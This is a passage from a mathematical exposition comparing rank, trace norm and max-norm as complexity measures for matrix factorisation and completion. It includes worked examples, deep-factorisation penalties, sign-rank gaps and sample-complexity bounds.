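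Every rank-one sign matrix has max-norm 1, because each row of its factors is a single number of size 1. The max-norm is convex by the same argument as for the trace norm, since the squared row lengths of two pairs of factors add when we place the pairs side by side. Every weighted average of rank-one sign matrices therefore has max-norm at most 1. The identity is one such average, because when we average ssᵀ over all sign vectors s, the diagonal entries are always 1 and the others cancel.

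But some matrices with max-norm 1 are not averages of rank-one sign matrices. One example is the matrix with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Its max-norm is 1, since its rows have length 1 and the other factor can be the identity. The sum of its top two entries and its bottom-left entry, minus its bottom-right entry, is 4/√2, or about 2.83. For any 2 by 2 rank-one sign matrix the same sum is at most 2, so it is also at most 2 for any average of them. Dividing the matrix by √2 gives entries ½, ½, ½ and −½, and the resulting matrix is the average of four rank-one sign matrices.

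Grothendieck's inequality limits how much a larger matrix of max-norm 1 must be shrunk to become an average of rank-one sign matrices. For any table of weights A, let p be the largest value of the sum of A_ia s_i t_a over all choices of signs, and let q be the largest value of the sum of A_ia (x_i · y_a) over all unit vectors x_i and y_a of any dimension. Then q is at most K_G times p, where K_G is a constant between 1.67 and 1.79 that doesn't depend on the table's size. If a matrix of max-norm 1 lay outside the set of averages of rank-one sign matrices scaled up by K_G, some plane would separate it from that set, and the plane's coefficients would be weights A that violate the inequality. So dividing any matrix of max-norm 1 by 1.79 is enough to make it such an average. There are only 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁻¹ rank-one sign matrices of size n × m, and Srebro and Shraibman's sample bounds for the max-norm use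 that count.

This also explains why the two norms treat a single large entry differently. Cai and Zhou note that, up to a factor of 1.79, the max-norm is the smallest total weight needed to write X as a weighted sum of rank-one pieces whose vectors have largest entry 1 in absolute value. For the trace norm, the vectors have length 1. In a 1,000 by 1,000 table, a piece that adds 1 to every cell and a piece that adds 1 to a single cell both have max-norm 1, but their scaled trace norms are 1 and 0.001.

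### Weight decay on longer products

Let X be a product of L matrices, W₁W₂⋯W_L, as in a linear network with L layers of weights. Balzano and colleagues describe such networks as mainly of theoretical interest, and useful because some of their behaviour also appears in nonlinear networks. The inner dimensions are all at least min(n, m), so the product can be any n by m matrix. Weight decay penalises the sum of all squared weights. Dividing this sum by L gives the earlier penalty when L = 2.

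For a single number s = w₁w₂⋯w_L, the arithmetic mean of the squares is at least their geometric mean:

(w₁² + … + w_L²)/L ≥ (w₁²⋯w_L²)^(1/L) = |s|^(2/L)

The two sides are equal when every factor has absolute value |s|^(1/L). For a matrix the smallest penalty is the same expression summed over the singular values:

min (‖W₁‖²_F + … + ‖W_L‖²_F)/L = σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …

To reach this value, split the singular value decomposition X = PΣQᵀ evenly. The first matrix is PΣ^(1/L), the last is Σ^(1/L)Qᵀ, and all those between are Σ^(1/L). Each has squared Frobenius norm σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …, so their mean is the same. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, prove in three steps that no other factors do better:

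1. The sum of σᵢ(X)^(2/L) is at most the sum over i of the products σᵢ(W₁)^(2/L)⋯σᵢ(W_L)^(2/L), which follows from a classical inequality for the singular values of a product.
2. Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz to more than two factors, bounds this by (‖W₁‖²_F⋯‖W_L‖²_F)^(1/L).
3. That is the geometric mean of the squared norms, which is at most their arithmetic mean.

(σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)^(1/p) is called the Schatten-p norm, or quasi-norm if p is below 1, and here p = 2/L. Two factors can produce the same penalties if we use different norms on them. Shang, Liu and Cheng (2016), in *Unified Scalable Equivalent Formulations for Schatten Quasi-Norms*, prove that measuring U by a Schatten-p₁ norm and V by a Schatten-p₂ norm gives a Schatten-p norm on X, with 1/p = 1/p₁ + 1/p₂. Frobenius norms on both (p₁ = p₂ = 2) give p = 1, the trace norm. Trace norms on both give p = ½,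 the same as weight decay on four matrices, because the trace norm of each factor is equivalent to weight decay on a product of two matrices.

### From a sum to a count

The exponent 2/L changes how much large and small singular values cost.

| Singular value | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

At L = 2 the penalty on the largest of these values is 100 times that on the smallest, and at L = 10 it is only 2.5 times. At L = 100 the three penalties are 0.955, 1 and 1.047. As L grows, the penalty on any nonzero singular value approaches 1 while the penalty on zero stays 0, so the total approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank. At any fixed L, though, a tiny singular value still has a small penalty, such as about 0.06 for a value of one millionth at L = 10.

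The half-empty ratings table shows the same movement. The lowest-penalty completion that matches the three known ratings sets the missing one to 1 at L = 2, about 2.0 at L = 3 and about 3.2 at L = 4. At L = 5 the missing rating jumps to 25, the one-factor answer, and stays there for all larger L.

Fitting a fully known table shows what happens to each singular value. With the loss ½‖Y − X‖²_F, a penalty weight of λ = 1 and Y = diag(5, 2, 0.5), the fits are:

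| Penalty | Singular values of the fit | Data values below this become 0 | Smallest nonzero value in a fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 2 (trace norm) | 4, 1, 0 | 1 | none |
| L = 3 | 4.60, 1.40, 0 | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| L = 10 | 4.94, 1.88, 0 | 1.46 | 1.30 |
| Rank | 5, 2, 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

One reason Shang and his co-authors give for preferring smaller p is that the trace norm shrinks all singular values by the same amount. With more matrices in the product, the large values shrink less and the cut-off becomes abrupt. At L = 2, when a singular value rises past the threshold, its fitted value grows gradually from zero, while at L = 3 it jumps to 0.74. Kamber and Parhi derive this threshold for every L and show that the best product is unique unless a singular value of Y lies exactly on the threshold.

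So limiting the rank and limiting a norm are the two ends of one scale, and the number of matrices in the product sets the position on it. Bounds on prediction error can follow the same scale. The bounds in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) change from norm-based to rank-based as p falls.

### The loss of convexity

For L above 2, the penalty on X is no longer convex. At L = 3, diag(10, 0) and diag(0, 10) each have a penalty of 4.64, but their midpoint, diag(5, 5), has a penalty of 5.85. The penalty satisfies the triangle inequality, as the trace norm does, but multiplying X by c now multiplies the penalty by |c|^(2/L) instead of |c|. At L = 3, halving a matrix therefore leaves 63% of its penalty.

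As a result, training can stop at a poor solution. Starting from all-zero weights, moving one suitably chosen entry in each matrix to t changes the product by t^L. The penalty grows as t², as it did for two factors, but at L = 3 the gain in fit grows only as t³, so the penalty outweighs the gain for small t. The zero product is therefore a local minimum however strong the pattern in the data, and training with weight decay from small enough weights ends there.

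*A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) shows that the layers are still balanced at every point where the gradient is zero, as they were for two factors. But the problem in X is no longer convex, so balance doesn't guarantee that the point is a good solution. When Kamber and Parhi factorised random matrices into three and four layers by gradient descent, they therefore had to search exhaustively over the training settings to find the global minimum at each penalty strength.

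Adding a nonlinearity does not restore convexity. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) studies ReLU networks, whose hidden units replace negative values with zero, and defines the cost of a function as the smallest weight-decay penalty of any network that computes it. With more than two layers of weights and at least two inputs and two outputs, the set of functions with cost at most 1 is not convex, so the cost does not come from a norm. The paper leaves open whether the quasi-norm it builds from this cost is within a constant factor of a true norm.

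## Matrices that are simple by one measure and complex by the other

The identity matrix and the matrix with a single large entry show that neither low rank nor low max-norm implies the other. Less artificial examples show how much the two measures can differ and what must be true of a matrix for them to disagree.

### Long tails of singular values

A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with singular values 1,000/k² for k = 1 to 1,000 has rank 1,000, the highest possible, because none of these values is zero. The values fall from 1,000 to 250, 111, 62.5 and eventually 0.001. The trace norm is their sum, 1,000 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 1,644, which is only 1.64 times the trace norm of the leading term.

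Any rank limit below 1,000 excludes this matrix, but a rank-10 matrix can approximate it very closely. The best rank-10 approximation has a root-mean-square error of 0.017, while the matrix's entries have a root-mean-square size of 1.04.

The same model poorly approximates the identity matrix of the same size. All 1,000 singular values are 1, so the best rank-10 fit accounts for 1% of the sum of squared entries. The identity's trace norm is 1,000, which is lower than the 1,644 of the matrix with decaying singular values but is the highest possible for a matrix of this size with a Frobenius norm of 31.6. Srebro proves that the trace norm is at most √rank times the Frobenius norm, so the rank is at least the square of the trace norm divided by the Frobenius norm. This lower bound is 2.5 for the matrix with decaying singular values and 1,000 for the identity. A full-rank matrix can therefore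 satisfy a trace-norm limit because its singular values fall off quickly or because they are all small, but it has a good low-rank approximation only in the first case.

### A completion problem with two answers

In the half-empty ratings table, one factor filled the missing cell with 25, and the least trace norm filled it with 1. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, constructed a 4 by 4 problem in which the two answers are much further apart. Six entries are known, two of them 1 and four of them a large number R. With R = 100, the table and two ways to complete it are:

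| Row | Known entries | Least trace norm | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ? ? 1 100 | 100 1 1 100 | 1 100 1 100 |
| 2 | ? ? 100 ? | 1 100 100 1 | 100 10,000 100 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 100 ? ? | 1 100 100 1 | 1 100 1 100 |
| 4 | 100 ? ? ? | 100 1 1 100 | 100 10,000 100 10,000 |

The first completion has rank 2 and singular values 202 and 198, so its trace norm is 400. The rank-1 completion is uuᵀ with u = (1, 100, 1, 100), and its trace norm is the squared length of u, which is 20,002.

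Any rank-1 completion must contain the large numbers. In row 1, the entry in column 4 is 100 times the entry in column 3, and a rank-1 matrix must have the same ratio in every row. Row 2 has 100 in column 3, so it must have 10,000 in column 4. By the same argument, row 4 must have 10,000 in column 2. Other rank-1 completions exist, but none has a trace norm below 20,002.

No completion has a trace norm below 400. The matrix with 1s in the four cells that hold the known 100s, and 0s elsewhere, has spectral norm 1, so by duality the trace norm of any completion is at least the sum of its entrywise products with that matrix, which is 4 × 100. Li and colleagues consider only completions of the form UUᵀ, and the one in the table is the unique minimum among those. Without that restriction, other completions also reach 400. One has 1s in row 2, column 4 and row 4, column 2, and 0s in the other eight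 empty cells. Its rank is 4, so minimising the trace norm here does not single out the lowest-rank matrix among the minimisers.

For general R the two trace norms are 4R and 2R² + 2, so their ratio grows without limit as R increases. Which completion is better depends on what the table records. The value 10,000 is right if the rows are rectangles' widths, the columns their heights and the entries their areas, but impossible if the entries are scores out of 100. Li and colleagues built the example to show that gradient descent from very small factors finds the rank-1 completion.

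### Reproducing a pattern of likes and dislikes

To compare the measures on whole families of matrices, Srebro and Shraibman start from a table Y of likes (+1) and dislikes (−1) and consider every real matrix X that reproduces it with margin one, meaning X_ia Y_ia ≥ 1 in every cell. They define three numbers for Y:

- the sign-rank, the smallest rank of any such X
- the max-complexity, the smallest max-norm of any such X
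- the trace-complexity, the smallest trace norm of any such X, divided by √(nm)

The margin does not affect the sign-rank, because multiplying X by a large enough positive constant makes its entries as large as required without changing its rank. It does matter for the norms, because without it one could make them arbitrarily small by shrinking X towards zero. For an n by n table, the trace-complexity is at most the max-complexity, and both lie between 1 and √n.

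| n by n pattern | Sign-rank | Max-complexity |
|---|---|---|
| +1 everywhere | 1 | 1 |
| +1 on the diagonal, −1 elsewhere | 3 | 3 − 4/n |
| +1 on and above the diagonal, −1 below | 2 | about (2/π) ln n |
| Hadamard matrix | between √n and n^0.8 | √n |

In the diagonal pattern, each user likes a different film. Its margin is at least 1/3 for any n. *Estimating the Optimal Margins of Embeddings in Euclidian Half Spaces* gives the exact best margin, n/(3n − 4), and the table's entry is its inverse. The pattern is also simple in rank. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0* (2019) describes a construction that takes n different points v₁, …, v_n on the unit circle and sets X_ij = v_i · v_j − (1 − ε). For small enough ε, X_ij is positive only when i = j, and X has rank 3.

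But the same matrix does not have both low rank and low max-norm. With 1,000 equally spaced points, neighbouring points are so close together that ε has to be about 0.00001, and after rescaling to margin one, the low-rank matrix has largest entries of around 200,000. The matrix with max-norm below 3 is the table of +1s and −1s itself, which has rank 1,000.

The triangular pattern can be pictured as films ordered from mild to frightening, with user i liking every film from position i onwards, so a single position on that scale describes each user. The matrix with entries 2(j − i) + 1 has the right signs and rank 2, and for n = 1,000 its entries range from −1,997 to 1,999.

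Its max-complexity grows with n. Srebro and Shraibman use an earlier result that, for this pattern, the table of signs itself has the smallest possible max-norm, which equals its trace norm (the sum of its singular values) divided by n. The singular values come in pairs, the first close to 2n/π, the next a third of that, then a fifth, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … grows as the logarithm of n, and so does the max-complexity. It is about 5.4 for n = 1,000 and 9.8 for n = 1,000,000, while the sign-rank stays at 2.

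*Randomized Communication and Implicit Representations for Matrices and Graphs of Small Sign-Rank* (2023) proves that, in a family of patterns with sign-rank 3, the best margin also stays above some positive constant exactly when the family does not contain arbitrarily large triangular patterns.

### Rank small, max-norm large

An n × n Hadamard matrix Y has entries of +1 and −1 and perpendicular rows, so its singular values all equal √n. If X reproduces Y with margin one, the sum of the entrywise products of X and Y is at least n². That sum is at most the trace norm of X times √n, the spectral norm of Y, so the trace norm of X is at least n√n, and both complexities reach their maximum, √n. For n = 1,024 that maximum is 32, and the sign-rank is between 32 and 256. The lower bound on the rank holds only if X must match every sign. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (2026) shows that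 if X only has to match the pattern approximately, a rank that grows more slowly than any power of n is enough.

Srebro and Shraibman showed that, for any power r, there is an n by n pattern whose max-complexity exceeds (sign-rank × log n)^r. Max-complexity therefore cannot be bounded by any polynomial in the sign-rank and log n. The Hadamard matrix and the triangular pattern don't establish this, because the Hadamard matrix is hard by every measure and the triangular pattern's gap is only logarithmic.

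The construction takes the Kronecker product of p copies of the k by k triangular pattern, so n = k^p. The Kronecker product of two matrices replaces every entry of the first with that entry times the second matrix. Each copy at most doubles the sign-rank, which is therefore at most 2^p. Each copy also multiplies the max-complexity by that of the triangular pattern, roughly log k, so the product has a max-complexity of about (log k)^p. Increasing k therefore raises the max-complexity without raising the bound on the sign-rank. If log k = 2^p, the sign-rank times log n is at most p × 2^(2p), but the max-complexity is around 2^(p²), up to a factor c^p for some constant c. The Hadamard matrices of size 2^p come from the same construction with k = 2, where each copy multiplies the max-complexity by only √2.

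Later work found a gap of the largest possible kind. In *Sign-Rank vs. Discrepancy*, Hosseini, Hatami and Lovett measure a pattern's discrepancy. Each cell gets a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the imbalance is the largest difference between the weighted likes and dislikes in any block of rows and columns. The discrepancy is the smallest imbalance that any choice of weights can achieve. Linial and Shraibman proved that the max-complexity is at most 1/discrepancy and at least an eighth of that, as stated in *A note on a problem in communication complexity* (2012).

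Hosseini and colleagues constructed N by N patterns with sign-rank 3 whose discrepancy is at most N^(−c) for a fixed c > 0. The patterns' max-complexity therefore grows as a power of N, although three coordinates per user and per film can reproduce every sign. By contrast, they note that patterns of sign-rank 2 have discrepancy at least an inverse power of log N.

The trace-complexity can be small when the other two are large. Take a 4,096 by 4,096 table of +1s and replace a 256 by 256 corner with a Hadamard matrix. The corner has Frobenius norm 256 and rank 256, so its trace norm is at most 256 × 16 = 4,096. The rest of the table has rank 2 and a trace norm of at most √2 × 4,096. Adding the two and dividing by 4,096 gives a trace-complexity below 2.42. The max-complexity and the sign-rank are both at least 16, because the corner alone requires that. Srebro and Shraibman prove that this gap,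 a factor of about the cube root of n, is the largest possible apart from constants. The gap arises because the trace norm averages over rows, so a complicated corner of a large table adds very little to it. The trace norm therefore gives no protection if the observed entries all fall in that corner.

### From a small max-norm to a small rank

In the other direction, every matrix with a small max-norm is close, entry by entry, to a matrix of low rank.

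The proof uses random projection. Let X have max-norm M, and choose factors whose rows all have length at most √M. Multiply every row of both factors by the same random matrix, so that each becomes a row of k numbers. With suitable scaling, the dot product of two new rows equals the old one on average, with a typical error of order M/√k. The chance that the error in one particular cell exceeds ε falls exponentially in k(ε/M)². There are nm cells, so k only has to grow as the logarithm of nm for all of them to be within ε at once. Srebro and Shraibman state the result as follows: for any ε below M there is a matrix X′ that differs from X by at most ε in every entry, with

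rank of X′ ≤ 9 (M/ε)² ln(3nm)

For the million by million identity matrix and ε = 0.5, the bound on the rank is about 1,030. Some matrix of that rank, about a thousandth of the identity's, has entries above 0.5 on the diagonal and below 0.5 everywhere else.

An approximation can be close in every entry and still have a large total error. The off-diagonal entries of this X′ are typically about 0.03 in size, and there are 10¹² of them, so the squared errors sum to around a billion. The all-zero matrix has a squared error of only one million. The projection still separates the diagonal from the other entries, which is useful for finding which film a user likes, but it fits poorly by squared error, the measure that the singular value decomposition optimises.

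The ε-rank of a matrix is the smallest rank of any matrix that matches it to within ε in every entry. In *The Approximate Rank of a Matrix and its Algorithmic Applications*, Alon, Lee and colleagues (2013) bound the ε-rank of various matrices and use it in algorithms that find approximate equilibria of two-player games.

When every entry of a matrix has size at least 1, an error below 1 in each entry cannot flip any signs. The lemma therefore bounds the sign-rank of a sign pattern by 10 × (max-complexity)² × ln(3nm). The Kronecker products of triangular patterns show that there is no such bound on max-complexity in terms of sign-rank.

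Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, strengthened the projection result. The older argument keeps the signs but may lose most of the margin, whereas they prove that a dimension of order log(min(n, m))/margin² is enough to keep nearly all of it. They project only one set of vectors, say the films', and then choose a new vector for each user. Once the vectors of the films a user dislikes are multiplied by −1, a user vector of length one with margin μ exists exactly when no weighted average of the film vectors is shorter than μ. Random projection preserves the lengths of these averages well enough that a suitable user vector must exist, although the proof does not construct it.

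Nobody knows whether the logarithm in these bounds is necessary for sign patterns. If it isn't, ever larger tables with a fixed margin must have bounded sign-rank. Several researchers conjectured that there are counterexamples. One main candidate was the family of tables whose rows and columns are labelled by strings of bits, with +1 where two strings differ in exactly k positions. Göös, Harms and colleagues (2025) ruled this family out in *Sign-Rank of k-Hamming Distance is Constant* by proving that its sign-rank is at most exponential in k, regardless of the length of the strings. According to *Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals* (2026), the sign-rank of the other main candidate, a construction by Sherstov and Storozhenko, is still unknown.

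### Bounded entries remove the gap

The low-rank matrices with a large max-norm all have large entries. The triangular pattern's rank-2 matrix has entries from 1 to 1,999 in absolute value, and the rank-1 completion of the 4 by 4 matrix has entries from 1 to 10,000. This is unavoidable, because Srebro and Shraibman show that the max-norm of any matrix is at most its rank times its largest absolute entry.

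To see why, let X have rank k and no entry larger than R in size. Choose k rows of X that span the largest volume. Every other row is a combination of these k, and no coefficient can exceed 1 in size, since otherwise swapping that row in would give a larger volume. So X = UVᵀ, where U is an n by k matrix of coefficients between −1 and 1 and Vᵀ is a k by m matrix made of the chosen rows. Each row of U has length at most √k and each row of V has length at most R√k, and the product of these bounds is Rk. Cai and Zhou's bound, R√k, is sharper.

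If a rank-k matrix X reproduces a sign pattern and its entries all have absolute values between 1 and R, the pattern's max-complexity is at most R√k. A pattern with large max-complexity therefore needs a matrix with either high rank or very uneven entries. The rank-3 matrices behind Hosseini and colleagues' patterns must have entries whose sizes differ by a factor that grows as a power of N. If R is fixed, the random projection lemma gives the opposite inequality up to a logarithm, so rank and squared max-norm are nearly equivalent measures of complexity.

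Ratings are bounded, but the inequality also requires predictions in the unobserved cells to stay in range, which a rank limit alone does not ensure. In the 4 by 4 problem, every rank-1 completion has an entry above 100, so capping the entries at 100 requires a higher rank.

### Few strong factors or many weak ones

A rank limit without a norm limit suits tables in which a few influences, of any strength, apply to every row and column. One example is a table of rectangle areas, or of any other quantity that is the product of a row property and a column property. Another is a table of users and films in which every user wants films above some threshold on a common scale. Two coordinates are enough to describe each user, however many users there are. Measured by norm, both kinds of table become more complex as their entries grow or the scale gets finer.

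Low norm suits tables that consist of many small, separate patterns. Suppose that users form 100 groups, each of which likes only its own separate set of films, and that the table records likes as 1 and everything else as 0. The table has rank 100 and max-norm 1. *Discrepancy of geometric incidences* (2026) gives the relevant rules for max-norm: placing matrices along the diagonal of a larger matrix, with zeros elsewhere, gives the largest of their max-norms, and repeating rows or columns does not change the max-norm. The rank of the larger matrix is the sum of their ranks. If each group's part of the table instead had rank 3 and max-norm 5, the whole table would have rank 300 and max-norm 5.

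*Block structure in boolean matrices of bounded factorization norm* (2025) proves that tables of separate groups are the only tables of 0s and 1s with a max-norm of at most 1. Goh and Hatami (2025) call these tables blocky matrices in *Block complexity and idempotent Schur multipliers*. Mathematicians conjecture that every table of 0s and 1s with a bounded max-norm can be built by adding and subtracting a bounded number of blocky matrices. The best bound so far on that number grows as a power of the logarithm of the table's size. In that sense a low max-norm does impose a structure of groups and overlaps on such tables, but it doesn't limit the number of groups.

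Search engines that represent texts as vectors have to fit tables of this second kind, in which each row is a query, each column is a document, and only a few documents out of millions are relevant to each query. The dimension of the vectors, usually at most 4,096, limits the rank of the table the engine can produce. Bangachev and colleagues asked why this limit does not stop such engines from working on very large collections. DPR, for example, searches about 20 million passages with vectors of dimension 768.

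If each query has k relevant documents, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to get every sign right, which is 21 for k = 10. But if there are a million documents and any ten may be the right answer to some query, a bound that Bangachev and colleagues quote limits the margin in 21 dimensions to about 0.003, so a small change to a document could change the results. With unlimited dimensions, the best margin is close to 1/(2√k), about 0.16. They prove that a dimension of order k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents, is necessary and sufficient for a margin of order 1/√k. Because this dimension grows only logarithmically with n, vectors of moderate dimension can serve enormous collections. In practice, the margin, which is a condition on norms, is the requirement that matters, and the dimension only has to be large enough to allow it.

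## How many observed entries each limit needs

A matrix X that fits the observed entries of a table Y is useful only if it also fits the rest. Let D(X) be the average loss of X over the whole table and D_S(X) its average loss over the |S| observed cells. The learning-theory guarantees below limit the gap D(X) − D_S(X) for every X in a class at once, because the learner picks X after seeing the data. They require the observed positions to be random but assume nothing about the values in Y, which may be ratings, noise or the choices of an adversary. They don't guarantee a good fit. If Y is pure noise, no simple matrix will fit many observations, so D_S(X) will be large. Recovering Y exactly needs assumptions about Y itself.

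Suppose first that the loss is 1 for a wrong sign and 0 for a right one, and that the learner fixes a single matrix X before seeing any data. Checking X on random entries is then like estimating the bias of a coin. The probability that D(X) exceeds D_S(X) by ε or more is at most e^(−2|S|ε²), which is about 0.0003 for 10,000 observations and ε = 0.02. If the learner can choose among N matrices, the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most N times as large. The class of matrices is infinite, so using this bound requires finding a finite N for it.

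### Counting the sign patterns of low-rank matrices

Srebro, Alon and Jaakkola's *Generalization Error Bounds for Collaborative Prediction with Low-Rank Matrices* finds N for matrices of rank k by counting their sign patterns. Two matrices with the same signs make the same mistakes, so they count as one.

Each entry of UVᵀ is a polynomial of degree 2 in the k(n + m) entries of the factors. A theorem by Warren limits how finely polynomials can cut up space: r polynomials of degree at most d in q variables leave at most (4edr/q)^q regions in which none of them changes sign. With r = nm, d = 2 and q = k(n + m), this gives at most

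(8em/k)^(k(n+m))

sign patterns. For n = m = 1,000 and k = 5 that is about 2 to the power 121,000, out of the 2 to the power 1,000,000 patterns that a table of this size can have. The count can't be much too high. If we fix the films' rows in general position, each user's signs are one way of cutting m points in k dimensions with a plane through the origin, and there are many such ways. This gives at least m^((k−1)n/2) patterns when m is above k², or about 2 to the power 20,000 in the example.

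Multiplying the coin-toss probability by the number of patterns gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every X of rank at most k satisfies

D(X) < D_S(X) + √( (k(n + m) ln(8em/k) + ln(1/δ)) / (2|S|) )

In the example, k(n + m) is 10,000 and the logarithm is 8.4. If the learner sees half of the million cells, the bound allows the error on the whole table to be 29 percentage points higher than on the observed half. If it sees every cell, the true gap is zero, but the bound still allows 20 points. Lowering the bound to 10 points on a square table takes k ln(8em/k)/0.01 observations per user, which is about 4,200 here, more than the 1,000 films available. The bound becomes useful for larger tables because the number per user grows only with the logarithm of m. With a million users and a million films, about 7,600 ratings per user are enough, less than 1% of the table.

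For losses that depend on the size of the prediction, the pseudodimension replaces the count of sign patterns. It is the largest number of cells that can be chosen, with a threshold for each, so that matrices in the class produce every pattern of "above" and "below" in those cells. Subtracting a constant from a polynomial leaves its degree unchanged, so Warren's theorem applies again, and the pseudodimension of the rank-k matrices is at most k(n + m) log₂(8em/k). In the example, this bound is about 121,000, compared with 9,975 free parameters.

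Standard results turn a pseudodimension into a bound on the gap. Srebro and Shraibman give it for any monotone loss and any distribution of positions, provided that D(X) weights the cells by the same distribution. For a loss between 0 and 1 the gap is at most

6 √( (k(n + m) log₂(8em/k) log₂(|S|/(k(n + m))) + log₂(1/δ)) / |S| )

With k = 5 and all million cells observed, the bound is 5.4, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Its growth rate is still informative, with the number of observations needed growing roughly as k(n + m) log(m/k).

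Complexity is not additive in general, so we cannot bound the complexity of rank-k matrices by writing each as a sum of k rank-one matrices and adding up their complexities. The paper constructs a class of functions with pseudodimension at most five for which sums of two functions from the class have infinite pseudodimension. The polynomial count avoids this problem because it handles the whole product at once.

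### Random signs and the trace norm

Counting patterns fails for a limit on the trace norm, because any table of signs, multiplied by a small enough number, satisfies the limit. The size of the predictions has to enter the measure of capacity. Rademacher complexity is such a measure. Give every observation t a random sign σ_t, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and compute

R = the average, over the random signs, of max (1/|S|) Σ σ_t X_(i_t, a_t)

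where the maximum is over all X in the class and (i_t, a_t) is the position of observation t. R is the extent to which the class can fit pure noise in the observed positions. If the loss changes by at most L when the prediction changes by 1, the expected value of the largest gap is at most 2L times R, averaged over samples.

Let Γ be the n by m matrix that holds the sum of the random signs in each observed cell and 0 elsewhere. Then Σ σ_t X_(i_t, a_t) is the sum of the entrywise products of Γ and X. Because the trace norm and the spectral norm are dual, the maximum of this sum over matrices X with trace norm at most A is A times the spectral norm of Γ. So R is A/|S| times the average spectral norm of Γ.

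The spectral norm of Γ depends on where the observations fall. Suppose 100,000 observations fall evenly on a 1,000 by 1,000 table. Each row of Γ then has about 100 nonzero entries and length about 10. Random rows are nearly orthogonal, so the spectral norm is only about twice the length of one row, or 20. The Frobenius norm is 316. If A = 1,000M, so that the scaled trace norm ‖X‖_tr/√(nm) is at most M, then R is about 0.2M. For any square table with evenly spread observations, R is about 2M√(n/|S|).

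A proof also has to allow for rows that by chance receive more observations than others, which adds a logarithm. Srebro and Shraibman's bound, for a uniform sample of more than n log n positions with n the larger side, is

D(X) < D_S(X) + K L √( (M²(n + m)(ln n)^(3/2) + ln(1/δ)) / |S| )

for every X with scaled trace norm at most M, where K is a constant that does not depend on the problem. Foygel and Srebro (2011), in *Concentration-Based Guarantees for Low-Rank Matrix Reconstruction*, sharpened the underlying estimate of R to a single factor ln n under the square root.

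Apart from logarithms, the rank bound has k(n + m)/|S| under its square root and the trace-norm bound has M²(n + m)/|S|, so M² = ‖X‖²_tr/(nm) replaces the rank. If the mean squared entry of X is at most 1, the Frobenius norm is at most √(nm), the trace norm is at most √k times that, and M² is at most k. A rank-5 matrix with entries between −1 and 1 therefore needs no more observed entries under the trace-norm bound than under the rank bound, apart from logarithms and constants. Some matrices need far fewer. For example, the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with singular values 1,000/i², for i = 1 to 1,000, has full rank but a scaled trace norm M of only 1.64, so its trace-norm bound is comparable to the rank bound for a matrix of rank 2.7.

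### What the max-norm gains

For the max-norm, counting works again. Up to Grothendieck's constant, at most 1.79, the matrices with max-norm at most M are M times averages of the 2^(n+m−1) rank-one sign matrices. An average cannot match random signs better than the best of the matrices in it. For one fixed sign matrix, the sum Σ σ_t X_(i_t, a_t) adds up |S| random signs and is typically about √|S| in size. The largest of N such sums averages at most √(2|S| ln N). Putting in N and dividing by |S| gives a value of R of at most about 2.1M√((n + m)/|S|). Srebro and Shraibman's full bound, for L = 1, is

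D(X) < D_S(X) + 17 √( (M²(n + m) + ln(1/δ)) / |S| )

The max-norm bound has no logarithm of n and, more importantly, holds for any distribution of the observed positions, as the rank bound does. Every entry of a sign matrix has size 1, so a sum of |S| random signs behaves the same way whether the cells are spread over the table, lie in one column or are a single cell drawn repeatedly. The trace-norm bound above needs a uniform distribution because a rank-one matrix of trace norm 1 can put all of its weight into the sampled cells.

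The max-norm guarantee needs fewer observations but a stronger assumption about the matrix. Foygel and Srebro show that, with a max-norm limit, on the order of r(n + m)/ε² observations are enough to predict with a mean absolute error within ε of that of the best rank-r matrix, if no entry of that matrix exceeds 1 in size. With a trace-norm limit, their guarantee needs ln n times as many observations, but it only requires that the squared entries average at most 1, so a few entries can be very large.

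Srebro and colleagues point out in their paper on maximum-margin factorisation that learning both factors does not require many more observations than learning one. If the films' rows V were already known and only the users' rows had to be learned, the standard bound for linear prediction would have n where the bound for both factors has n + m. For a square table, the bound for both factors therefore requires twice as many observations, apart from logarithms.

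### Scale and margin

| Limit | Term in place of k in k(n + m)/\|S\| | Logarithm | Allowed positions | Changes when X is rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank at most k | k | log(m/k) | any distribution | no |
| Scaled trace norm at most M | M² | log n | uniform | yes |
| Max-norm at most M | M² | none | any distribution | yes |

Multiplying X by 100 doesn't change its rank or signs, so the rank bound for wrong signs stays the same, but both norm bounds get a hundred times worse. This would make the norm bounds arbitrary when only the signs matter, so the version for signs uses a margin γ. The fraction of wrong signs in the whole table is less than the fraction of observed cells where X_ia Y_ia is at most γ, plus 12(‖X‖_max/γ)√((n + m)/|S|) and some smaller terms. The learner can choose γ after seeing the data, so if X is multiplied by 100, multiplying γ by 100 leaves the bound unchanged.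 A larger γ shrinks the second term but counts more observed cells as errors.

If X has rank k and no entry above B in size, the second term becomes proportional to (B/γ)√(k(n + m)/|S|). The rank bound lacks the factor B/γ, the ratio of the largest prediction to the margin, so the two bounds can require different amounts of data. The triangular pattern of likes and dislikes has sign-rank 2, but for n = 1,000 its max-complexity is about 5.4, so it counts as a pattern of rank 29 in the norm bound. For Hosseini and colleagues' patterns of sign-rank 3, the rank bound requires far less data once the table is large. The norm bound requires far less for the table of 100 separate groups of users, which has rank 100 and max-norm 1.

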